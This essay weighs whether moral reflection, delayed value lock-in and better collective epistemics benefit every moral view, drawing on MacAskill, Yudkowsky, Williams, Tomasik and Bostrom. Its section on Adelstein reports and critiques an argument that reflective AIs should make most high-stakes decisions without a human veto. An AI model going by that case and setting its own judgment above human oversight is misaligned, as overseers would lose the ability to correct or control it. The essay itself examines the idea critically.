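# Is Better Moral Reflection Good on Every Moral View?

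## What counts as better reflection, and what "good on every moral view" means

Moral reflection is the practice of examining one's own values in light of arguments, facts and experience, with some readiness to change them. Moral deliberation is when groups or whole societies do this together. Many people who think about the long-term future believe that more and better reflection would improve the world whatever turns out to matter morally. If they are right, then a utilitarian, a Catholic and a deep ecologist, who disagree about what a good world is, should each expect a better world by their own standard when humanity thinks harder before committing itself.

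Suppose an alliance of governments controls AI systems that are far more capable than any human expert and could enforce a charter for as long as anyone can foresee. The charter would settle who owns the resources beyond the solar system, whether an owner may create minds that suffer, and what rights digital minds have. The philosopher William MacAskill raises these questions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and says he has no good answers. The alliance could write today's majority opinion into the charter and make it permanent. Or it could adopt a provisional charter for 20 years, while citizens use AI systems to examine what they want from the future. Waiting would appeal to some people less than others, even though it looks prudent. A party that would win the vote today would give up a certain victory, and people who believe their values came from God may see nothing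 in them to revise.

### Three proposals that are easy to run together

The provisional charter mixes AI-assisted moral reflection, better collective epistemics and delayed value lock-in.

AI-assisted moral reflection helps people work on their values. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle very advanced AI, describes one such tool in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). The tool, called "reflection scaffolding", is an AI program that acts as a Socratic coach, helping users understand themselves and find their way through hard situations. Researchers have also tried such methods on groups. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes how Klingefjord and colleagues combined people's comparisons of values in particular contexts into a "Moral Graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that both the process and its output were fair,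 even if their own value did not win. That figure measures acceptance, not whether anybody's values improved.

According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), moral reflection involves testing one's judgments against reasons, counterexamples and the need for coherence, and people can do this without first deciding whether moral truths exist. Persuasion can change people's values without this testing. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and that the shifts persisted for 14 days. A lasting change in values therefore doesn't show that someone has reflected.

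*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers a finer test, designed for judging whether an AI system distorted a user's values in a real conversation. A changed position does not count as distortion if the user weighed the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically their own. The test also exempts a change of values that follows naturally from correcting a factual mistake. It works tolerably well for sorting transcripts, but it relies partly on the user's feeling of authenticity, which skilled persuasion can also produce.

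Collective epistemics is how well a society forms true beliefs and reasons about decisions. Forethought's sketches under this heading include reliability tracking, which would show how a speaker's past statements on a topic have held up, and provenance tracing, which would show where a claim or figure came from. A country's citizens could have both without ever questioning any of their values. They would pursue the aims they already have, admirable or vile, with better information. Forethought allows that very deep disagreements about values might remain in its "more sensible world".

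Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values controls the future and hardly anyone can change it. The means of delaying it are mostly legal and diplomatic, such as limits on claiming resources in space, or clauses under which a major law lapses unless legislators renew it. MacAskill quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. A modern case is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders created it under interim agreements and began to negotiate definitive ones after five years, which came into force four years later. Forethought credits the temporary form, which didn't require any moral philosophy, with helping to bring in countries other than the United States.

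Reflection could also happen without delay. Millions of people could examine their values with an excellent AI coach while two companies divide up the solar system, and reach their conclusions too late to affect the division. So an argument for one proposal does not carry over to the others. For example, someone can want expiring laws and better fact-checking but object to an AI that coaches children in ethics.

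### From extrapolated volition to viatopia

A detailed early version of the idea comes from AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans, and concluded that its programmers should not write their own moral principles into it. He starts with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says his volition is for box B because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

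Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to humanity as a whole and to far more than facts. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky argued, among other things, that present moral opinion may look barbaric in a few decades, as racially segregated buses already did in 2004, and that the programmers have no right to a larger vote than anyone else. He meant the scheme as a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish.

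Yudkowsky also named ways extrapolation can fail. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want, and "muddle" is contradiction in it. "Distance" is how hard it is to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, people would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, they would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to heed a distant future self's warning against an act much more readily than an instruction to act.

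In coherent extrapolated volition a machine predicts the outcome of moral growth, whereas in the long reflection living people would go through it. The long reflection is a proposed period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), an interview with MacAskill by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested spending hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection before humanity spreads its errors into space. MacAskill's warning example was Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but convinced that some people could live well only if others were slaves. In passages from the interview collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill pictures perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years.

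By September 2018 the figure had grown to perhaps a million years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill also distinguished the long reflection from Yudkowsky's scheme. He said that telling AI systems to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He thought they should supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people keep making the moral judgments or hand that task over only gradually.

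In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes three stages for humanity. It first makes itself safe from existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently losing its potential, then undertakes the long reflection, and only then realises its potential. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives Ord's estimate of the reflection's length as "centuries (or more)". It also records an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that the safety stage would itself require irreversible choices. AI may shorten the reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thought could achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

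MacAskill has since moved to a more general idea, "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026) defines as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is. The long reflection is one form such a state could take. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with "protopianism", which deals with urgent problems one at a time. He thinks a society can recognise a good position without knowing its destination, just as a teenager with no career in mind can see that a good education keeps options open. *Viatopia* provisionally lists features of such a position, including wealth, peace, and citizens who are able and motivated to reflect on their values.

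The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of a 2026 interview, describes the idea as locking in a deliberative process instead of an outcome, and compares it to the US Constitutional Convention. Viatopia is therefore itself a commitment to a lasting process, which people who object to open-ended deliberation itself may see as much like the lock-in it should prevent.

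### The strong claim and its weaker relatives

In the first of the 2018 interviews, MacAskill said that a reflecting society should commit itself only to things that seem "extremely good for basically whatever moral view" might prove correct. The examples were greater intelligence (other things being equal), better empirical understanding, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. "Seem" and "basically" leave some room. Without them, the claim takes this form:

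EV(v, intervention) > EV(v, baseline), for every moral view v

Here EV(v, x) is the expected value of the world according to view v if society takes option x, which is the sum of the values v assigns to the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The intervention is one of the three proposals, and the baseline is whatever would happen without it. This is the strong form of "good on every moral view". A single counterexample refutes it, and anyone can invent a moral view on which reflection is the worst possible thing. The claim is therefore interesting only if "every" is limited to views that people hold or would seriously defend.

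A test of the strong form must say whose probabilities it uses to calculate expected value, because people with different moral views often disagree about facts too. A believer who expects divine judgment and an atheist, for example, will assign different probabilities to the same outcomes. Another complication is that some moral views consist of duties and prohibitions and do not rank outcomes at all. MacAskill (2025) replies in *Better Futures* that any plausible view of this type will need some stand-in for "good", if only to hold that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. That seems right for such extreme comparisons, but it is less clear that the stand-in would settle whether a society ought to examine its sacred commitments.

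Defenders of reflection could instead make a weaker claim, such as that the intervention is good on most moral views. But whether that is true depends on how one counts views. Splitting hedonism into ten variants, for example, adds nine views to the count.

They might say instead that the intervention is good on average, with each view weighted by someone's credence, or degree of belief, in it. Suppose a person has 90% credence in a view on which reflection loses 1 unit of value and 10% credence in a view on which it gains 100. The average is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1, so the intervention is good on average even though it makes the world worse on the view this person thinks nine times as likely. Calculating this average also requires a common unit for comparing gains on rival views. An average may still be a reasonable guide for one uncertain person, but it gives someone convinced of the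 losing view no reason to agree.

A subtler fallback is to claim only that better reflection is good according to the views people would hold after reflecting. A woman who values her childhood faith above all else might reflect for years, lose it, and be glad that she reflected. By her new values, the intervention was a success, but those values are a product of the very reflection being judged. A thorough indoctrination would pass the same test if its victims ended up grateful. The argument is not quite circular, since people can reflect at length and regret it. But it comes close to assuming its conclusion, because anyone who doubts that reflection improves values will doubt, for the same reason, judgments based on the values it produces.

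Idealised values are the values a person would have after reflecting under conditions that the person endorses. If the woman chose her conditions beforehand, she has more reason to accept the outcome than she would have to accept the result of indoctrination. But this protection is limited, because people disagree about which conditions are good, and someone can accept every step of a procedure and still recoil from the result.

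### Compared with what, and judged by whom

The strong form is neither true nor false until the baseline, the alternative to reflection, is specified. For example, a group with firm values might assign a worth of 100 to a future permanently shaped by its own values, 5 to one permanently shaped by its rivals' values, and 40 to one that follows long reflection. These numbers are invented. If the group has probability p of winning an immediate contest to lock in values, the contest is worth 100p + 5(1 − p), so reflection is the better choice only when p is below about 37%. A weak group and a strong group with identical values would therefore reach opposite verdicts. If the baseline is instead drift, in which markets and rivalry between states determine the future and nobody steers it, even the strong group might prefer reflection.

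The verdict also depends on whether one consults the people who now hold a view or their idealised selves. When the distance between the two is short, in Yudkowsky's sense, the choice hardly matters, because people would accept the correction on hearing it. When the distance is long, the choice may determine the verdict. Yudkowsky held that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter, and that nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. Traditionalists can make the same complaint about a defender of reflection who says that they would thank us later. "Good on every moral view" is the strongest claim, and the hardest to establish, when the judges are people as they are now.

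### The moral views at issue

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, and moral anti-realism denies this. Neither view settles which acts are right or wrong, so a utilitarian can be either a realist or an anti-realist. For a realist, reflection is valuable as far as it brings people closer to the moral truth. MacAskill suggests that anti-realists can replace the idea of a correct moral view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Many anti-realists will accept this, but others may give authority to the values they have now and so see any change in those values through reflection as a loss.

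On a person-affecting view, moral importance lies in the welfare of people who already exist or will exist anyway. Creating more happy people does not in itself make the world better. Long delays therefore matter differently on this view than they do for someone who counts trillions of possible future lives.

Suffering-focused views give special priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness. They overlap with what Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA excerpts, calls downside-focused value systems, which mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely, given what we know about the world. Gloor's category depends on facts as well as values, so a person's values could start or stop counting as downside-focused after the person learns how likely terrible futures are.

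On a linear view, twice the resources, well used, produce twice the value, without limit. A second galaxy is worth as much as the first, so the use of distant space matters more than any other question. Linear views can still conflict sharply. On totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold, and subtracts value if its welfare falls below it. If a million minds each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 5, their total value is plus one million on totalism and minus four million on the critical-level view. Every further galaxy of such minds widens the gap. *For A Deep Reflection* uses this conflict as a reason to think carefully before settling space, since acting on the wrong theory could turn the largest project in history into a disaster.

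## The case that reflection helps every moral view

The case for reflection starts from needs that different moral views share. For example, a totalist and a critical-level theorist would fill a galaxy with different populations, but neither could do so if their civilisation had ruined itself through war. Defenders of reflection have offered four arguments, which support somewhat different conclusions and fail at different points.

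### Goods that any society could use

The political philosopher John Rawls coined the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, intelligence, freedom of thought and wealth. Someone who wants to found an orchestra and someone who wants to sail around the world can both use health and money. In Forethought's *Viatopia*, MacAskill extends the idea to "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming for. His provisional list is material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

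MacAskill puts moral reflection on a second list instead, of conditions that help a society steer towards the best states and away from dystopias. That list also includes keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. Wealth helps a society pursue the goals it already has, but better steering helps a particular moral view only if the society chooses goals that view approves of. A totalist, for example, gains if deliberation leads to large happy populations and loses if it leads to a ban on them. So the analogy with Rawls supports peace and knowledge fairly directly, but the case for reflection needs the further premise that the arguments that win in open debate will tend to favour the view in question, or at least not hurt it much.

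Even for the first list, "whatever future its people are aiming for" is a bit too strong. A monk under a vow of poverty can give away unwanted wealth and be no worse off, but a society can't give up technological capability so easily, because if one group declines to use it, another probably will.

### What races waste

Brian Tomasik, a writer who gives priority to reducing suffering, makes a different argument in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013). He uses "positive-sum" to mean that every party gains, which is stronger than the usual meaning that total gains exceed total losses.

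Tomasik imagines several teams racing to build powerful AI. Each is under pressure to produce a system that can win, even if it is much worse than what the team would ideally want and ignores what the other teams want. If the teams could restrain the race, they would have time to negotiate over what the AI should do. Tomasik expects this to benefit people who want to reduce suffering too, since developers in a hurry are less likely to add safeguards against, for example, scientific simulations whose inhabitants can suffer. This argument works even if nobody's values improve, because the teams can avoid the losses from the race while keeping their original aims.

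Tomasik also imagines medieval people who develop technology so quickly that they reach the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but he thinks they would still have made worse decisions than people who had centuries longer to learn. On this account, the outcome depends on how much wisdom a society has by the time it reaches a given level of technological power. He therefore favours speeding up philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation relative to technology. He is unsure about economic growth, which brings trade and tolerance but also faster technology.

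The slowdown has to be general, because if only the thoughtful teams pause, the reckless ones win. Tomasik says such selective reflection could make things worse. MacAskill is fairly hopeful about this problem in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He compares a slowdown in AI development to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating in any single round, but both can keep cooperating if they play repeatedly and can see each other's moves. The United States could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year and keep its word, and China could then do the same. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both countries would want this if AI progress became very rapid, because an economy that doubles every six months would threaten whoever currently holds power.

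This seems to be the most secure of the four arguments, since wasted resources are a loss to almost anyone who wanted to use them. But it supports only keeping the peace and taking time, and people could use that time to bargain without examining their values.

### Keeping the best option available

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, thinks the firmest conclusion of careful philosophy so far is that people are very far from knowing what they ought to value, or even what rational decision-making is. He concludes that the most important thing for now is to preserve option value, meaning the ability to eventually do the best thing with as many resources as possible. Extinction would destroy that ability, as would a permanent charter that turned out to be mistaken.

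Suppose a society must choose between two futures and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. The right choice would produce 100 units of value and the wrong one 10. If the society chooses now, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. If reflection would raise its chance of choosing correctly to 80%, the expected value would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, so it should accept any delay that loses less than 27 units of value. If reflection would leave the chance at 50%, the option to reflect first adds no expected value.

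For someone already certain which future is better, choosing now is worth 100, while waiting is worth at most 100 and might end up worth 10. That person may still want to wait if somebody else would make the choice today. But option value itself appeals to people who doubt their own values, especially those who doubt them most.

MacAskill gives another reason to entrust the future to a method of inquiry instead of a set of conclusions. He thinks a good enough way of reflecting is probably much easier to hit on than a good enough set of values. People or AIs using a somewhat mistaken method may find and correct its mistakes, whereas those with somewhat mistaken values will more likely try to preserve those values. That's plausible for many errors, but not all. If a society gives no weight in its inquiry to complaints from beings it classes as tools, more inquiry by the same method will not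 reveal that mistake.

There is also a case for closing some options early. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a paper summarised in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), concerns the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems begin to improve AI very rapidly. That may be the last time the parties are equally ignorant about some crucial outcomes. Deals made under such ignorance tend to divide resources for mutual benefit, while later deals reflect bargaining power. The summary also mentions ways to void deals that were clearly misconceived at the time. If this is right, postponing every commitment could leave weaker parties with fewer options than a binding promise to share would have.

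### Insurance against moral catastrophe

The philosopher Evan Williams gives the fullest version of the argument from moral error. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), he uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, such as slavery or the Holocaust. He thinks present-day Western societies are probably committing a wrong of this kind without knowing it.

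One of Williams's reasons is historical. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, even though they crucified people and kept slaves. Almost every past society had terrible moral blind spots, and Williams sees little reason to think the present generation is the first without any.

His other reason is a probability calculation. Suppose someone is 95% confident in each of 15 independent claims, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe and that the high rate of imprisonment isn't one. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one is false. Williams considers 54% conservative, partly because many possible errors exclude each other. For example, a society cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 possible errors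 excluded each other, the chance of some catastrophe would be 15 × 5% = 75%. If they could only occur together, it would be 5%. Williams grants that a single general reason, such as the falsity of moral realism, would remove all the worries at once, and he addresses his argument to fellow realists.

Williams doesn't think a society can guard against each error separately. It might be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and money spent on protecting the environment can't also feed the hungry. Nor can anyone hedge against a mistake that nobody has thought of. He therefore recommends a general kind of insurance, in which society gets better at discovering its mistakes and acting on what it discovers. Discovery takes more than philosophy. If it is wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily, somebody must also find out that dolphins are self-aware, somebody must design a net that spares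 them, and the fishermen or their legislators must hear about it. Acting on discoveries takes savings, adaptable cities and laws that later generations can change.

Williams's warning example is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent the Civil War. If the states had ratified it, the amendment would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out later amendments on the matter. Williams says that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong and opposed making the policy irrevocable. This argument is meant to apply to every moral view, but it is not obvious that it does, because a slaveholder with no such doubts would have seen permanence as the amendment's purpose.

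The possible gain is very large. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, but admits that it's less clear how much anyone can do to improve the quality of the future. The 10% also depends on the moral view. Someone who thinks that a peaceful, decent life on Earth is nearly as good as things can get would put it far higher and see less to gain.

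Better moral reflection could also require large sacrifices. Williams would consider some on the scale of a war, including lower living standards, less privacy, and a medical system that aims more at keeping people productive than at relieving the suffering of the old and dying. He concedes that these measures might later need to be reversed, but on some moral views they would be grave wrongs from the start.

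### Influence times resources

A simple model helps to show who gains. Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay supplies the intuition behind it, which is that greater wisdom leaves the proportions of people with different values unchanged and gives each group more "pie". Let s be a moral view's share of influence over how society uses its resources, and let R be the total of usable resources. The amount that serves the view is s × R. If s₀ and R₀ are the values without reflection, and s₁ and R₁ the values with it, the view gains when

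s₁ × R₁ > s₀ × R₀

Suppose that a more thoughtful and peaceful world would have three times the usable resources.

| Influence without reflection | Influence with reflection | Resources serving the view, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.6 → 1.8 | triples |
| 60% | 20% | 0.6 → 0.6 | breaks even |
| 60% | 10% | 0.6 → 0.3 | loses half |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05 → 0.3 | gains sixfold |

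If influence stays fixed, as Tomasik's intuition assumes, every view gains from a larger R. But moral reflection changes people's minds, and one view can gain a larger share of influence only if others lose some of theirs. A view with 60% influence can at most rise to 100%, while a view with 5% could in principle grow twentyfold. Holders of a dominant view, or of any view they expect to lose the argument, therefore have a reason to object, even if they accept everything Tomasik says about the waste of races.

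Two of the four arguments, societal primary goods and the avoidance of races, involve raising R, which can benefit everyone at once. The other two, option value and insurance against moral error, mostly concern s, because their expected benefit is that better values will have more influence later. Not every view can gain influence this way, so these two arguments appeal to people who care more about being right than about the success of their current beliefs.

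Whether reflection helps a view again depends on the baseline, because s₀ may be much lower than the view's influence today. If fashion and commercial pressure would otherwise reduce a view's influence from 60% to 15%, the view does better in a reflective world where it keeps 20%, even without extra resources.

The model assumes that value is linear in resources. If all the quantities are certain, this assumption affects only the size of the gain, because the two worlds rank in the same order on any view that always values more resources over fewer. With gambles, the assumption can also change which option is better. In the essay on making the future better, Forethought says that a country should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it. On a linear view, both are worth 0.8 × R. The preference makes sense if each extra slice is worth less than the one before, or if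 agreeing to share makes the pie bigger. At the other extreme are views that a society can satisfy completely. For example, people who want only one unspoiled Earth gain nothing from a second galaxy.

The model also assumes that no view suffers harm from what the others do. To drop this assumption, let h be the harm that a view sees in each unit of resources that others use. The value of the world to that view is then

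s × R − h × (1 − s) × R

With s at 20% and h at 0.3, this comes to 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04 when R is 1, and it falls to −0.12 when R triples. The view has kept its share of influence and now has three times the resources, but the world is worse by the view's own standard. A critical-level theorist could be in this position if totalists used most of the new resources to create enormous numbers of lives below the threshold. Tomasik himself warns that giving everyone more resources need not make the outcome better for everyone when their goals conflict.

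### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In the arguments so far, people do the reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further and proposes that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought. He wants the AIs in charge to examine moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, rather than preserve the values of 21st-century humans.

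He expects AIs to make better decisions than people because they will be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Developers can aim directly for compassion and honesty, whereas evolution shaped human character without regard to morality. Advanced technology will also raise problems that may be too hard or come too quickly for humans, such as how to divide up outer space without wasting it in competition.

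Adelstein doesn't think it would be enough for AIs to give advice. He says that giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People also ignore moral advice they dislike. He thinks most people would not care much if a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals was enormously important. If AIs only advise, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people are least willing to correct.

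Adelstein estimates the stakes by ranking three kinds of future. In an optimal world, society uses its resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, it balances reasonable moral views, and in an unguided world, no particular values direct it. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. The unguided world, which he expects if humans keep control, would then have less than 1% of the optimal world's value. Well-designed reflective AIs would probably reach the optimal world if moral realism is true. If it is false, they would act like a parliament of the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. If 50% of people would end up as totalists, 30% with a person-affecting view and 20% with a critical-level view, the theories would have votes in those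 proportions.

The essay sets demanding conditions for the handoff. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. They should be skilled philosophers who sometimes hold views that no human holds, and they should remain willing to revise their values, but only for good reasons. They need to be intelligent enough for the decisions they will make and have a good record on smaller ones, such as running a company. Before the full handoff, humans should spend a period making the big decisions in consultation with AIs. If the handoff comes early, Adelstein would like a legal way for humans to take back control. To guard against power grabs, he suggests requiring rival companies' AIs to agree on a plan before governments hand over power.

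Philosophical skill may be the hardest of these conditions to check, because nobody has a set of known correct answers to compare against. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that AIs can, even in principle, get the major questions of ethics right. He rates the answers of current models above those of most undergraduates and somewhat below those of doctoral students. He proposes that human philosophers grade the reasoning of one generation of AIs, those AIs grade the next, and so on, since it is usually easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it. On Forethought's podcast, the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Carl Shulman suggests training several superintelligences to reason in different ways, finding out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trusting it on the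 others. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this could fail if getting ethics right depends on starting with the right intuitions, which success in physics or forecasting might not reveal.

He replies to the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that the default would disenfranchise far more beings. He expects almost all future minds to be digital, and thinks humans may well neglect their interests. One way to hand off is to give political rights to digital minds, who would then outnumber human voters. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs directed the use of everything beyond it. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to better decisions. Anyone who values self-government in itself won't accept that last point. The argument about numbers is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how many digital minds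 there will be and whether they matter morally.

Adelstein answers the worry that reflective AIs would reach alien conclusions by arguing that human values will change beyond recognition anyway, probably towards whatever spreads best. Only a lock-in could stop this, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on every later society. This is a fair reply, and in the model it lowers s₀ for everyone.

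He also argues that people have reason to want what they would want after more reflection. Someone about to drink poison has reason to stop, even if they don't know it's poison. But the drinker, like Yudkowsky's Fred with his two boxes, is wrong about a fact, and learning it wouldn't change their aims. Moral reflection may change people's aims, and the example doesn't show that they have reason to serve aims they don't yet have.

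A related worry is that reflection might make values more coherent than people want. Adelstein replies that anyone who thinks rationality requires coherence should welcome the change, and anyone who doesn't should expect philosophically skilled AIs not to care much about coherence either. The second part of this reply assumes that the AIs' attitude would match the truth about whether rationality requires coherence. If there is no such truth, their attitude may depend on how developers trained them, and training that rewards consistent arguments could make them value coherence a great deal.

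Adelstein's proposal goes beyond the modest claim for reflection. It moves the final judgment from people to machines, which MacAskill in 2018 wanted to avoid or do only gradually. It also drops the claim that each view will gain by its own standard. Adelstein favours a handoff partly because AIs would do things that most people oppose, so many people would count some of the results as losses by their present values. If moral realism is true, his AIs would optimise the world for the correct theory, and he notes that the best world on totalism might be actively bad on a critical-level view. Leaving the solar system to humans would satisfy people whose concerns are mostly local, but it would do little for a critical-level theorist, who cares just as much about lives in distant galaxies.

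## Views on which waiting costs too much

In the option-value example, a society should accept any delay that loses it less than 27 units of value. Moral views disagree about how much value a delay loses. A ten-year delay matters little to somebody who cares about the next billion years, but it matters a great deal to a patient with five years to live, and on any moral view that puts that patient first.

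### Who is in a hurry, and why

On a person-affecting view, waiting is bad mostly because people die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would have saved them, each year of delay means 62 million more deaths. On this view, larger and happier later generations would not make up for those deaths.

People who discount the future care less about a benefit the later it comes, even if it is certain to come. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit loses half its weight in about 23 years. If a society delayed the good future by a century to reflect, the reflection would have to make that future about 19 times as good to make up for the delay, leaving aside what happens in the meantime. For a delay of 10,000 years, the factor would have 129 digits.

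Others put present victims first, such as the sick, the very poor or animals on factory farms. They think a society that deliberates while leaving these victims where they are has already chosen not to help them. Farmed animals complicate this view, because a chicken raised for meat lives only about six weeks, and almost none alive today would benefit from a reform next year. If only existing individuals counted, there would be little reason to hurry. The urgency comes from regarding the practice as a continuing wrong with new victims every day. Someone who thinks this may welcome moral reflection, hoping it will turn people against factory farming, and still refuse to make the animals wait until it is over.

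Growth-minded people value rising wealth and knowledge, either for their benefits or as part of what makes a civilisation good. Because growth compounds, it seems to them that a pause would set back every later year too.

### Risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), makes the most detailed case for hurrying. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and counts only people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette.

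His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

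(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

that is, when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much life a success would add. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

A more realistic model lets developers wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls (for a fall of 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105). Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the death rate after a success, 1/1400. The best time to launch is

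t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
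| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, ordinary deaths take about 2.5% of people a year. Waiting another year to launch is worthwhile as long as it is expected to save more people, by lowering the risk that the launch kills everyone, than ordinary deaths take in that year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is down to about 19%, wherever it started. Very slow progress also favours an early launch. A 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year justifies launching today in the model, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

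Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. By his formulas, a 3% discount rate lengthens it to 11.3 years, because discounting greatly reduces the weight of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. The same rate would cut the threshold in the now-or-never model from 97% to about 44%. So people who discount the future may be impatient with reflection but fairly patient about AI. If life after a success is also twice as good as life now, the delay drops to 6.7 years. Even a limitless improvement would only reduce it to 3.6 years, since people would still want a better chance of living to enjoy it.

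Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately. When Bostrom accounts for this caution by making each extra year worth less than the one before, the best delays get longer, but not dramatically.

Giving priority to the worse off shortens the acceptable wait further, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from the gamble, and the old and the sick cannot wait long for better odds. Bostrom considers a view that favors a longer wait, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, living much beyond 70 adds little, so the young would be risking a normal lifespan for a small gain. He rejects it because the drawbacks of great age are mostly illness, loneliness and failing powers, which the new medicine should relieve. He notes that even now, hospital patients over 80 place a high value on their remaining time. In one study, more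 than two thirds of them would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom's fuller models separate the years before anyone can build such a system from any pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it as an assistant. After a year or so, the easy gains run out. The best pause often lasts months or a few years, and in many scenarios it is better to speed up the earlier work so that this productive period comes sooner. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test the system, they do better to launch after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures than to fix a date in advance.

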